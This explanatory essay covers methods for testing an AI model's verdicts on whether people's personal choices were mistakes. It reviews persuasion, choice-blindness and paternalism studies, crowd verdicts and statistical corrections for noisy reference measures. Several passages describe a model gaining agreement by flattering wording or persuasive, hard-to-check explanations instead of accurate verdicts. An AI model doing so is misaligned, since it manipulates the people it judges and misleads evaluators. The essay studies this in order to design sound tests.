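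Flattery increases the effect. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), 238 people completed questionnaires and played an investment game that appeared to analyze their behavior. They then received fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received favorable predictions and half unfavorable ones. People rated the favorable predictions as significantly more valid, personal, reliable and useful. Those who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. A more reflective style of thinking made no significant difference.

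The worker might then agree that she is too generous to her family but deny that she is shortsighted, even if both describe the same cancellation. A model that learned to word its verdicts kindly could get more agreement without becoming more accurate.

### The effect of a persuasive explanation

A chatbot can also argue for its verdict, and current models are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation. Some participants talked to a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, while a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with the control group, champion debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters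 did. Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against an AI. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

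These systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants were forming opinions about public policy. People know far more about their own pensions than about most policies, so they may be harder to persuade there. But a chatbot that backs its verdict with a page of reasons about compound interest and life expectancy also makes many claims at once that the worker can't easily check.

Five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Asking the worker again after several months would therefore remove much of the persuasion's effect. But by then she may have seen how the choice turned out, which can also bias her answer.

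A conversation can even change the values by which a person judges her choice. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice for people facing dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire three times. Before writing their second piece of advice, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed, AI-written answer. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns. If the worker discusses her pension with a chatbot and then says she should have put herself first, a tester should ask her again a few weeks later.

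### Rating a machine's portrait of oneself

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with an AI companion for about a month. The participants also completed a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as security and tradition, and wrote three questions of the kind they might ask a possible friend. An AI then answered those questions, and two about wealth and community, as if it were the participant. Each participant rated four versions from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the AI had produced them. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 percent:

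| What the AI used to imitate the participant | All five questions | Participant's own three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with the companion | 77% | 77% |
| Questionnaire answers | 73% | 72% |
| Random values | 51% | 54% |
| The opposite of the participant's apparent views | 35% | 25% |

An AI with random values scored 51 percent, so the chats accounted for only 26 points of the 77 percent. Some participants gave that AI's answers middling ratings because the answers were pleasant and general. Even the deliberately opposite answers sometimes got high ratings. One man gave the top rating both to the answer based on his chats and to its opposite, because he didn't think they contradicted each other.

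The researchers compared the AI's predictions with each person's own questionnaire answers. The AI matched people's scores exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. When the 20 participants saw both value profiles without labels, 15 thought the one from their own questionnaire described them better.

The earlier answers also made it possible to see when people changed their minds. One participant had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The AI predicted 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and its explanation was that he didn't really think about it. He responded, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues regard this as a clear case of a fluent explanation leading someone to doubt his own answer. Another participant, a woman, had given caring for nature a high rating, and the AI gave it a low one. She thought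 the difference was fair because she did care but wasn't doing much about it, which looks more like reflection. Without their earlier answers, both would have seemed simply to agree with the AI.

The AI was wrong about national security because it assumed that a value the person hadn't mentioned didn't matter to them. In *Value Faces* (2026), a model that rates people's values from their conversations can answer "no data" instead of giving a rating. When researchers removed this option in early tests, models gave values that people hadn't discussed ratings that were too low. A model that judges mistakes also needs to be able to answer "no data", especially if the worker has told it nothing about her parent.

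The participants in Yun and colleagues' study were mostly in their twenties and judged portraits of their values rather than verdicts on particular choices. The same method would work for verdicts.

### Recording the person's view first

A tester should ask the worker whether canceling was a mistake, and how sure she is, before showing her the model's verdict. The worker should also write down her reasons and what would change her mind. Wu similarly recommends that annotators state the criteria for a decision before they commit to it. The worker's earlier answers should stay on the screen when she sees the verdict, so that she can't mistake the model's version of her reasons for her own.

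Her first answer may be wrong. If she had forgotten her employer's share, a verdict that mentions it may give her a good reason to change her mind. To distinguish learning from persuasion, the tester can tell a similar group of people about the employer's share without showing them a verdict. If about as many of them change their minds as in the group that saw the verdict, the information was probably responsible. If far fewer do, the people who saw the verdict were probably responding to the model's opinion or to the way it argued.

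### Showing people false verdicts

Even with a record of the first answer, a tester needs to know how many people would have agreed with anything the model told them, because such agreement raises a model's score whatever the quality of its verdicts. *Control verdicts* measure this, much as control rules did in the Ohio experiment. The tester assigns people at random to see either the model's real verdict or one of the following:

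- the opposite verdict, with an explanation of the same length and quality
- a verdict that the model wrote about someone else who canceled a pension, which shows how much agreement comes from the Forer effect
- the same verdict with a false cause, such as a colleague's bad advice, which shows whether people can judge the explanation at all

Agreement with the real verdict counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds agreement with the control verdicts. The test also needs a condition in which people are asked again without being shown a verdict.

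The control verdicts have to be as flattering as the real one. "You chose well because you put your family first" is more pleasant to hear than "you made a mistake because you neglected your future", so people may prefer it for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Comparing criticisms with equally harsh ones reduces this problem. An opposite verdict must also actually contradict the original, or people may reasonably agree with both.

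Many participants who noticed that photographs had been swapped said nothing because they thought the swap was part of the experiment. Telling people at the start that some verdicts are wrong would give them permission to object, and it would also be more honest. It probably wouldn't make them much better at telling which verdicts are wrong. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of eyewitness decisions, warnings helped people notice a swap sooner but didn't raise the share who noticed.

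False verdicts can also do harm. A worker who believes one might rejoin a pension scheme she can't afford, or spend years regretting a reasonable decision. The tester has to tell people which verdicts were false before they can act on them, and should preferably ask about low-stakes choices. Since false choices can change what people like, it would be wise to contact participants again later to check that the false verdict isn't still affecting them.

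Another approach gets around the bias blind spot by hiding whose choice it was. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants saw more bias in decisions they believed an algorithm had made than in their own, and were more willing to correct them. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that this happened even when the researchers showed people their own ratings and told them an algorithm had produced them. A tester could describe the worker's cancellation to her as a stranger's, ask whether it was a mistake, and only then reveal that it was hers. If the description leaves out her parent's care, though, she will have no more information than any other outsider when she judges it.

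## The judgment of other people

If the worker's own view is hard to get or hard to trust, a tester can ask outsiders instead, a method called third-party consensus. He describes the cancellation to a hundred people, asks each whether it was a mistake, and scores the model against the majority. The psychiatric researchers had to find their patients again months later, but a tester can collect a hundred strangers' opinions in an afternoon. Outsiders are also less likely to talk themselves into liking the choice, because they didn't make it.

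People agree almost completely about some errors. Armstrong's example is anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgment. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and almost nobody defends it as something people value. Such broad agreement is also good evidence of what the choosers themselves think. Anchoring affects people in general, so most of those it misled must belong to the large majority who call it an error.

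The same reasoning can fail for the worker. Suppose 90 percent of people think that canceling a pension is a mistake. The few who cancel may come mostly from the other 10 percent, in which case we could infer very little about them from the majority's view.

### What pharmacists buy

A tester can also look at what the best-informed people choose for themselves. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same dosage, directions and active ingredient. To find out who pays the difference, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, matched American households' purchase records with a survey of the main shopper's knowledge, field of study and occupation. The average household chose a national brand for 26 percent of its headache remedies, compared with 9 percent for pharmacists.

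Knowledge seems to explain most of the gap. The average respondent correctly named 59 percent of the active ingredients in well-known brands, compared with 85 percent for nurses and 89 percent for pharmacists. Nurses knew far more than lawyers, who had more schooling and higher incomes. Among shoppers who could name every ingredient and believed store brands were just as safe, occupation made little further difference. Free samples at work don't explain the result, since occupation also had a sizable effect among people who were not working at the time.

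Bronnenberg and colleagues infer error from this gap by assuming that a brand's true benefits are the same for experts and everyone else. Under that assumption, an informed shopper would buy a national brand about 9 percent of the time, while the average household does so 26 percent of the time. The 17-point difference, roughly two-thirds of the household's national-brand purchases, is then error. The estimate is rough, because the gap for pharmacists and physicians together is 15 points after adjusting for income, shop and other differences. A tester who took the pharmacists' usual choice as the right answer would reward a model for calling every purchase of Bayer a mistake, and the model would be wrong about a third of the time.

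Bronnenberg and colleagues also point out that brands can have placebo effects. A shopper who believes in Bayer may get more relief from it than from the same drug without the brand name. If someone corrects her belief, she saves four dollars but may get less relief. A pharmacist who doesn't share the belief would get no such benefit from Bayer, so the pharmacist's choice is a poor guide to hers.

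Experts' choices can also show that a textbook rule is too strict. For salt, sugar and baking soda, chefs bought store brands 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper, as the rule "same contents, lower price" predicts. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were more likely than others to buy the store brand in 148 and less likely in 93. On average, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 percent. A model that classified every premium paid for a branded food as a mistake would often conflict with what chefs buy for themselves.

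The worker's case is harder because two people deciding whether to save may want very different things from the money, whereas two people with a headache want much the same thing from a tablet, so it is reasonable to assume that aspirin benefits them equally. An actuary understands employer contributions and survival rates and probably keeps paying into her own pension, but she may have no parent who needs care.

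### Observers who prefer patience

People who judge others' choices may be reporting their own tastes. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) cites studies in which professional advisers steered clients toward the options the advisers had chosen for themselves. The paper's own experiment shows how this can happen even when the judges have nothing to gain.

In Cologne, 303 participants acted as "choice architects" and decided which options another person would have. One menu offered three:

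- €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

The architects could remove any options as long as one remained. They could also give their opinion without removing anything, by sending the chooser a message or marking an option as inadvisable. Across the menus, they removed the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time and the most patient one 5.1 percent of the time. About 38 percent of the architects never removed anything. When architects restricted the menu, they said in 65 percent of cases that the chooser was better off with the smaller one. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

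Ambuehl and colleagues considered two ways in which architects might generalize from themselves. Architects who often give in to impatience and regret it might try to save others from the same weakness, which would make the least patient architects the strictest. Or architects might want others to live up to their own preferences, which would make the most patient the strictest. The data fit the second pattern, which the researchers called *ideals-projective paternalism*. Among architects who restricted anyone, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a largest possible difference of €5.

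The gap grew to about €1.60 when architects had to pick a single option for the chooser. It stayed nearly the same when the researchers included architects who had never removed an option. Those architects were unwilling to interfere, but their opinions about what was good for the chooser followed their own tastes just as closely.

Economists often blame impatience on the pull of immediate money. If the architects had been correcting that bias, they would have removed fewer options when all the payments came a week later. They removed about as many, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience in general.

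The architects also guessed what choosers would pick from the full menus, and could earn money by guessing accurately. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects expected, although both groups were guessing about the same choosers. This is the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to assume that others would choose as we do. It led patient architects to misjudge their own restrictions, which they expected to constrain about as many people as impatient architects expected theirs to, but which constrained more.

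A panel that judges the worker would probably behave the same way. Suppose 70 of 100 raters save diligently and call every cancellation a mistake, while the other 30 never call one a mistake. Suppose also that, of 100 workers who canceled, 60 would call it a mistake on reflection and 40 would not.

| Model | Matches the raters' majority | Matches the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "mistake" | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
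| Gives every worker the verdict she would endorse | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

If the tester trained the model to raise its score in the middle column, the model would learn to ignore all the differences between workers. With a panel of spenders, the model would learn the opposite verdict but still ignore those differences.

The architects did respond to information about the chooser. In another part of the experiment, choosers said whether they were patient or impatient, and whether they were happy with this or often regretted their decisions. Architects let impatient choosers with regrets take about €0.31 less today than those who were content. A tester could therefore bring the raters' judgments closer to the worker's by telling them how she feels about her own habits. But then the raters would largely be repeating her self-report, which the tester already has.

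It would be better to copy the experiment's precautions. Ambuehl and colleagues asked architects about their own preferences three to six days before the main session, in a different format, so that they wouldn't choose for others just to match their earlier answers. A tester could take the same precautions when asking raters what they would do with a pension, then check whether their verdicts on the worker follow their answers. The tester should also hide what happened to her afterward, since raters who know the outcome tend to judge the decision by it.

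### What someone "really" wants

Experiments on the *true self*, the person someone is supposed to be deep down, suggest that the tester can't avoid the raters' tastes by asking whether canceling was what the worker really wanted, rather than whether it was wise.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe about a man whose feelings conflicted with his beliefs. Some participants read that he felt a strong distaste for gay people but had concluded, on reflection, that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read that he wanted to sleep with men but had concluded, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong. The researchers asked whether his belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was and the disapproving one wasn't, while conservatives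 tended to say the reverse.

Most raters seem to have taken the man's true self to be whichever side of him they agreed with, his belief or his feelings. In both versions, he had reached the belief by thinking the matter over. Raters who cared about reflective endorsement would therefore have counted the belief as part of his true self both times, and raters who trusted feelings over reflection would have rejected it both times.

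A 2009 experiment by Knobe and Roedder comes even closer to a tester's question. In the story they gave participants, Jim lives in a racist culture and believes he ought to favor his own race. Sometimes he feels a pull toward treating everyone equally and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop. Participants tended to say that Jim values racial equality. When the researchers reversed the story, so that Jim believed in equality but sometimes gave in to an urge to discriminate, participants tended to say that he did not value discrimination. Similarly, May and Holton found in 2012 that people are less inclined to accuse someone of weakness of will for giving in to a desire they consider good. That accusation means that the person acted against her own better judgment, which is very close to a verdict of error.

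Newman and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people assume everyone is good deep down, and that each observer decides what "good" means. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to think that Scrooge finds his true nature when he becomes generous, but few would say the same of a generous man who became a miser.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the earlier experiments with 803 Americans. They left out the one about homosexuality, partly because it involved religion. They measured effects by partial eta squared, the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Participants again saw changes for the better as closer to a person's true self than changes for the worse, but the effect was smaller than in the original (0.20 compared with 0.39). The match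 between a change and the rater's own politics had a much larger effect than before (0.35 compared with 0.04). The original political study had only 201 participants and used a different rating scale, so the increase may not mean much, but the replication leaves little doubt that the effect exists.

One could defend the raters in Jim's case by arguing that the urge he wants to suppress might be a better guide to his reflective view than the opinion he now holds. He absorbed his racism from his culture, and perhaps he would drop it if he had a fair chance to live among other people. But the story gave participants no evidence that he would. Liberals and conservatives also read the same account of the man in conflict and reached opposite conclusions about him, so they can't all have been detecting something in him.

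A model scored against such raters would be rewarded for presenting what they approve of as a discovery about the chooser. Thrifty raters would favor "deep down, she wants security," and raters who admire devotion to family would favor "deep down, she wants to look after her parent." Both sentences sound like findings about what the worker would endorse on reflection, but a model could produce either without any information about her.

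A tester can check for this by writing the same conflict twice with the sides swapped, as Knobe and Roedder did. In one story, a worker firmly believes she should save, but she keeps giving in and spending the money on her parent. In the other, she firmly believes she should spend it on her parent, but she keeps giving in to an urge to save. Each woman acts against her considered view, so each has made a mistake by her own standards. If the raters or the model find a mistake only in the story where they judge her action to be bad, their verdicts measure disapproval of the action.

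### Verdicts from a public forum

The largest ready-made collection of crowd verdicts comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on Reddit. People describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were at fault. Readers can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or reply that they need more information. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) takes its dilemmas from a dataset with more than 7 million verdicts, which researchers extracted from 15 million comments.

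*Controversy and Group Certainty* cites Scruples, a 2021 collection of 625,000 judgments of 32,000 posted dilemmas, about 20 for each, in which readers often disagreed. Giving each post a single label hides this disagreement. If 11 of 20 readers blame the poster, the label is "at fault," and a model that clears him is marked wrong even though nine readers agree with it. A tester can avoid this by comparing the model's confidence with the share of readers on each side.

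Researchers have used these posts to study the verdicts of language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected models' verdicts on 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant text before the post, then asked for a verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models discuss a post and decide together who was at fault. The distractor test is especially useful because a model that matches the crowd on the original posts could still change its answers when someone adds an irrelevant paragraph.

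Even if a model's judgments matched the forum's perfectly, we would not know whether the posters had made mistakes by their own standards, because the forum's readers judge blame. Suppose a worker writes that she canceled her pension to pay for her parent's care and that her sister is furious. Readers may well tell her that she did nothing wrong. She could agree and still wish she had found the money elsewhere. Another poster, whom everyone blames for missing a wedding, might be sure that he would miss it again. A test that equated being at fault with making a mistake would score the model wrongly in both cases.

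Readers also see only the poster's side of the story, so a poster who leaves out an awkward detail is judged on a version of events that makes them look better. The option to ask for more information helps only when readers notice that something is missing. A model that reads the same post is missing the same detail, so its agreement with the readers can't make up for the omission.

The forum data don't settle whether the posters accepted the crowd's judgment. The listed contents of the dataset for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* include the dilemmas, their labels, the models' verdicts and information about the comments, but not the posters' opinions of the verdicts. The posters would be unusually easy to ask, because they wanted a judgment, know what it was, and could be sent a message a month later. Ideally, they would have recorded their own view before reading any replies. Their answers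 might not apply to people like the worker, who never invited strangers to judge her and might resist a verdict that a poster would accept.

### When the model and the crowd have read the same things

When a model and a crowd agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they had reached their verdicts separately. Language models learn from public writing, and the crowd grew up with much of the same writing and helped to produce it. Both may label the worker's cancellation a mistake because articles about pensions nearly always describe such cancellations that way.

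Suppose the model and the crowd each judge 80 percent of choices correctly, and each verdict is either "mistake" or "not a mistake."

| How they reach their verdicts | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Always separately | 68% | 94% |
| Half the time separately, half the time from a shared convention | 84% | 86% |
| Always from a shared convention | 100% | 80% |

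In the first row, the model and the crowd are both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they are right in 64 of every 68 agreements. In the last row, the crowd's verdict gives the tester no information beyond the model's. Agreement becomes weaker evidence as it rises, so a tester who sees a very high match should ask where it came from.

A model may have read the forum posts and their replies in training, which is the most obvious form of overlap. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* used posts from early 2025 to reduce this risk. Newer models have later training data, so testing them would require newer posts. Recent posts also guard only against memorized answers. A model that has never seen a particular 2025 quarrel about a wedding guest list can still apply the convention it learned from thousands of similar earlier ones. Having several models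 debate the case doesn't remove the problem either, because they probably learned from much of the same text.

Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to take the possibility seriously, since GPT-4o agreed with human judges far better than it predicted people's choices. A tester with only the judges' opinions would have had no sign that the predictions were weaker.

To find out how many errors the model and the crowd share, the tester needs some cases where the choosers have given their own considered answer. Suppose there are 1,000 such cases, and the model and the crowd are each wrong about 200. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 40 of the same cases. If both are wrong on 150, something is misleading them. It could be a shared convention, or some cases could be hard for any outsider, perhaps because the description leaves out the parent who needs care. The overlap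 alone can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case the crowd would miss most of the model's errors.

Raters with different experience might share fewer of them. The tester could look for people who have stopped saving in order to care for a relative and who know things about that decision that advice columns leave out. But if they behaved like the architects in Cologne, they would tend to approve of whatever they had done themselves, so he would need to include some who canceled and some who kept paying.

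## Scoring a model when every reference measure makes errors

Regret, re-choice, self-report and the opinions of outsiders all misclassify some choices. A tester who knows roughly how often each one is wrong can still use them to score a model fairly. Suppose a model judges 1,000 choices, each by a different person, and 150 of these people would call their choice a mistake on reflection. The model flags 200 choices as mistakes and is right about 120 of them.

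| | Mistake by the person's own standard | Not a mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged choices that are mistakes, here 120 of 200, or 60 percent. *Recall* is the share of mistakes that the model flags, here 120 of 150, or 80 percent. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 890 of 1,000, or 89 percent. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never flagged anything would be right 85 percent of the time.

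Precision also depends on what share of the choices in the test are mistakes. This model flags 80 percent of mistakes and about 9 percent of other choices. If half the choices were mistakes, as in the question pairs that Horter and colleagues used, its precision would be about 89 percent. If only 5 percent were mistakes, its precision would be about 31 percent, and most of the people the model criticized would have done nothing wrong by their own standards.

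### What the tester sees

The tester doesn't know which 150 choices are mistakes. Suppose he gives everyone new information and lets them choose again, without showing them the model's verdict. Of the people who made a mistake, 60 percent change their choice. So do 10 percent of everyone else, perhaps because they misread the information or answer carelessly.

| | Real mistakes revised | Other choices revised | Total revised |
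|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 80 of 200 |
| Not flagged | 18 of 30 | 77 of 770 | 95 of 800 |
| Total | 90 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 175 of 1,000 |

If he counts every revised choice as a mistake and every other choice as sound, the model's precision is 80 of 200, or 40 percent, and its recall is 80 of 175, or 46 percent. Its accuracy is 78.5 percent, while a model that never flagged anything would score 82.5 percent. He would conclude that the model is worse than useless, although it is fairly good.

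### Working back to the true share

Take any group of choices, and let r be the share that are real mistakes. Let s be the rate at which people revise real mistakes and f the rate at which they revise other choices. The share of the whole group that people revise, q, is then

q = rs + (1 − r)f.

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = r(s − f), so

r = (q − f)/(s − f).

For the flagged choices, r = (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.60, which is the true precision. For the others, q is 95 of 800, or 11.9 percent, and the formula gives r = 3.75 percent, or 30 missed mistakes. The model therefore caught 120 of 150 mistakes, a recall of 80 percent.

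Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and gives some false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimates the two error rates from a sample that people have also graded. In a test of verdicts, the error-prone judge is the person's re-choice, which stands in for what she endorses on reflection.

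Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected revision rate understates the share of mistakes in a group when that share is above f/(f + 1 − s), and overstates it when the share is below. With these numbers, the threshold is 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, and the flagged choices are above it. Together, the two errors make any reasonably good model look worse than it is.

If the tester has a good estimate of f but none of s, he can set s to 1, which assumes that people revise every real mistake. The formula then gives 0.30/0.90, or 33 percent. Since s can't exceed 1, and a lower s would give a higher answer, at least a third of the flagged choices must be mistakes.

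The formula works only if people revise real mistakes more often than other choices, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states for model judges. The revisions alone can't confirm it. If only 40 percent of the flagged choices were mistakes, and people revised 10 percent of their mistakes and 60 percent of their sound choices, they would still revise 40 percent overall. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that, in general, swapping the two answers and their error rates leaves the responses unchanged, so someone has to specify which answer is which. The planner and reward with flipped signs created the same problem for inferring what a person wants from behavior. The normative assumption here, that people with good information tend to move toward what they would endorse, is much easier to accept.

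### If people see the verdict first

Now suppose the tester shows people the model's verdict before they choose again. People tend to go along with a confident explanation, so 30 percent of those whose sound choices the model flagged now revise them, up from 10 percent. The flagged group produces 72 + 24 = 96 revisions, and measured precision rises to 48 percent. If the tester still uses 10 percent for f, the corrected figure is 0.38/0.50, or 76 percent, even though the model's verdicts have not changed.

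| Sound choices revised after a flag | Measured precision | Corrected, assuming f is 10% | Corrected with the actual f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 48% | 76% | 60% |
| 50% | 56% | 92% | 60% |

In this case the correction increases the error, because it counts the extra agreement as evidence of mistakes and magnifies it. A developer who trained a model to raise the values in the third column could succeed by making its explanations more persuasive. If persuasion led people to revise sound choices at the same rate as mistaken ones, s and f would be equal, the revisions would contain no information about mistakes, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

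The tester can avoid this by not showing the verdict. If he has to show it, perhaps to learn whether people accept the explanation, he needs to measure f with control verdicts that wrongly call sound choices mistakes. Seeing a verdict can also raise s, so he has to measure both rates with the verdict on the screen. The same precautions apply when people label the cases used for calibration. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks a model's judgments against human labels, acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the model's verdict and so biased the labelers toward it.

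### Estimating how often people revise sound choices

Placebo re-asks provide an estimate of f, because the changes they produce are mostly noise. The experiments on choice axioms suggest how much noise to expect. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study revised 1.9 percent of the pairs of answers that already matched. In the Ohio experiment, people changed a choice to fit an absurd control rule in 20 percent of violations, though that figure includes obedience as well as noise. Neither figure directly measures f for choices like the worker's. The model's corrected precision would be 66 percent if f were 1.9 percent and 50 percent if f were 20 percent.

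That range is tolerable, but the effect on recall is much larger. With f at 1.9 percent, the formula gives about 137 missed mistakes instead of 30, and recall falls to 49 percent. With f at 20 percent, it gives a negative number of missed mistakes. Most choices are sound, so a small error in f, applied to 800 unflagged choices, shifts the estimate by more than the number of real mistakes among them.

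Placebo re-asks can also bias the estimate of f. Some of the repeated choices will be real mistakes, and a few people will notice them unprompted, which makes f look too high. Repeating only easy choices makes f look too low, because people change their minds most often when two options seem about equally good. The tester should therefore repeat a mixture of easy and close choices and report the score for each estimate of f.

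### Estimating how often people revise real mistakes

To estimate s, the tester needs choices that he knows are mistakes. He can get them by including questions that people sometimes get wrong and whose wrong answers nobody defends afterward. For example, he might offer two electricity contracts that differ only in price, and describe the cheaper one in a more confusing way. He then lets the people who picked the expensive one choose again, in the same way as everyone else, and the share who switch is his estimate of s. People have to make these mistakes themselves. If he altered the record of what they had chosen, many would defend a choice they never made, as participants did when experimenters swapped the photographs they had picked.

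However, the worker's cancellation isn't as easy to recognize as a planted slip. Bayle and colleagues make a similar point about the Ohio questions on transitivity. In two of the three, one option was clearly better on both average payoff and risk, so people who broke the rule probably hadn't been paying attention and could easily see the problem. In the third, the options were closer, and a violation could reflect what someone wanted.

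If people correct 90 percent of planted slips but only 60 percent of contested mistakes, the formula gives 0.30/0.80, or 37.5 percent, when the true precision is 60 percent. This underestimate is cautious, and it is close to the lower bound the tester could have had without planting any slips. The formula can also overestimate precision, because people may not bother to correct a slip that costs them a few cents, though they would correct a serious mistake. If they correct only 45 percent of the slips, the formula gives 86 percent. If they correct only 35 percent, it gives more than 100 percent, and the tester would at least know that the slips were unsuitable.

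Another method, which takes more work, is to study a small number of real choices thoroughly. The tester could give each person full information in both orders, several conversations over some weeks, and the best case for and against her choice. He would treat the considered answers as the truth and check how often the quick re-choice agreed with them. These answers will contain errors too, but they come from the kind of choice he wants to score, so I would trust them more than the planted slips wherever the two disagree.

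No correction can help if a measure never registers a mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects, so the formula found none either. A re-choice would fail the same way for contributions the worker can no longer make.

### How wide the margin of error is

Dividing by s − f also magnifies chance errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against using the correction indiscriminately and notes that the variance of the result grows with 1/(s − f)². The margin of error doubles when s − f is 0.5 and is five times as wide when it is 0.2.

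If the tester in the example estimates s from 100 planted slips and f from 100 placebo re-asks, his corrected precision is 60 percent, with a margin of about 18 points under the approximation in Lee and colleagues. The uncorrected estimate of 40 percent has a margin of only about 7 points, but it is biased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) credits Lang and Reiczigel (2014) with the method for including the uncertainty in s and f.

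Recall is much less certain. The estimate of 30 missed mistakes has a margin of error of nearly 100 either way, so the tester can't tell whether the model missed none or more than 100. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one rate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which of the two rates needs more data. In this example, precision depends more on s, so the tester should plant about five slips for every two placebo re-asks. Recall depends almost entirely on f, so nearly all the trials should be placebos. Even if he knew both rates exactly, 800 unflagged choices would leave a margin of about 36 around the 30 missed mistakes. A tester with a modest budget can measure precision reasonably well, but should probably report recall only as a range.

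### When the error rates vary

The values of s and f may differ between kinds of choice. Suppose 100 of the flagged choices are about money and 100 are about family, and 60 in each group are real mistakes. People revise 80 percent of their mistakes about money but only 40 percent of their mistakes about family, which are harder to admit. They revise 10 percent of sound choices of both kinds.

| Flagged choices | Revised | Corrected with s at 60% | Corrected with its own s | True precision |
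|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 52% | 84% | 60% | 60% |
| Family | 28% | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| Both together | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The combined figure is right, but a tester who used the average s for each group would report that the model understands money but not families. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* warns that one shared correction may fail when error rates vary from case to case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has the same limitation on a large scale. It estimates GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs of reviewers' comments and applies them to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates are the same throughout.

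The rates can also vary with the model's own verdict, even when nobody has seen it. Suppose the model and the public both rely on the same familiar stories about mistakes, so that people revise 70 percent of the mistakes the model flags but only 20 percent of those it misses. The average over all 150 mistakes is still 60 percent, but the corrected figures are 72 percent for precision and 96 percent for recall, when the true values are 60 and 80. The model seems to miss almost nothing because people overlook the same mistakes it does. Planted slips won't reveal this, because they are usually familiar mistakes. The tester has to study some unflagged choices as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

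### The ceiling set by people's own consistency

A perfect model would not get a perfect score on these tests. If it flagged exactly the 150 real mistakes, people would revise 90 of them and 85 other choices. Its measured precision would be 60 percent and its recall 51 percent. The imperfect model's precision of 40 percent and recall of 46 percent are much closer to these figures than to 100 percent.

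A tester can roughly estimate the ceiling by asking the same people the same question twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 Americans complete a two-hour interview and a set of surveys and experiments, then repeat everything but the interview about two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, people's second answers matched their first 79.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, given a person's interview and answers to other questions, matched that person's first answers 72.8 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3 percent, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's agreement with themselves.

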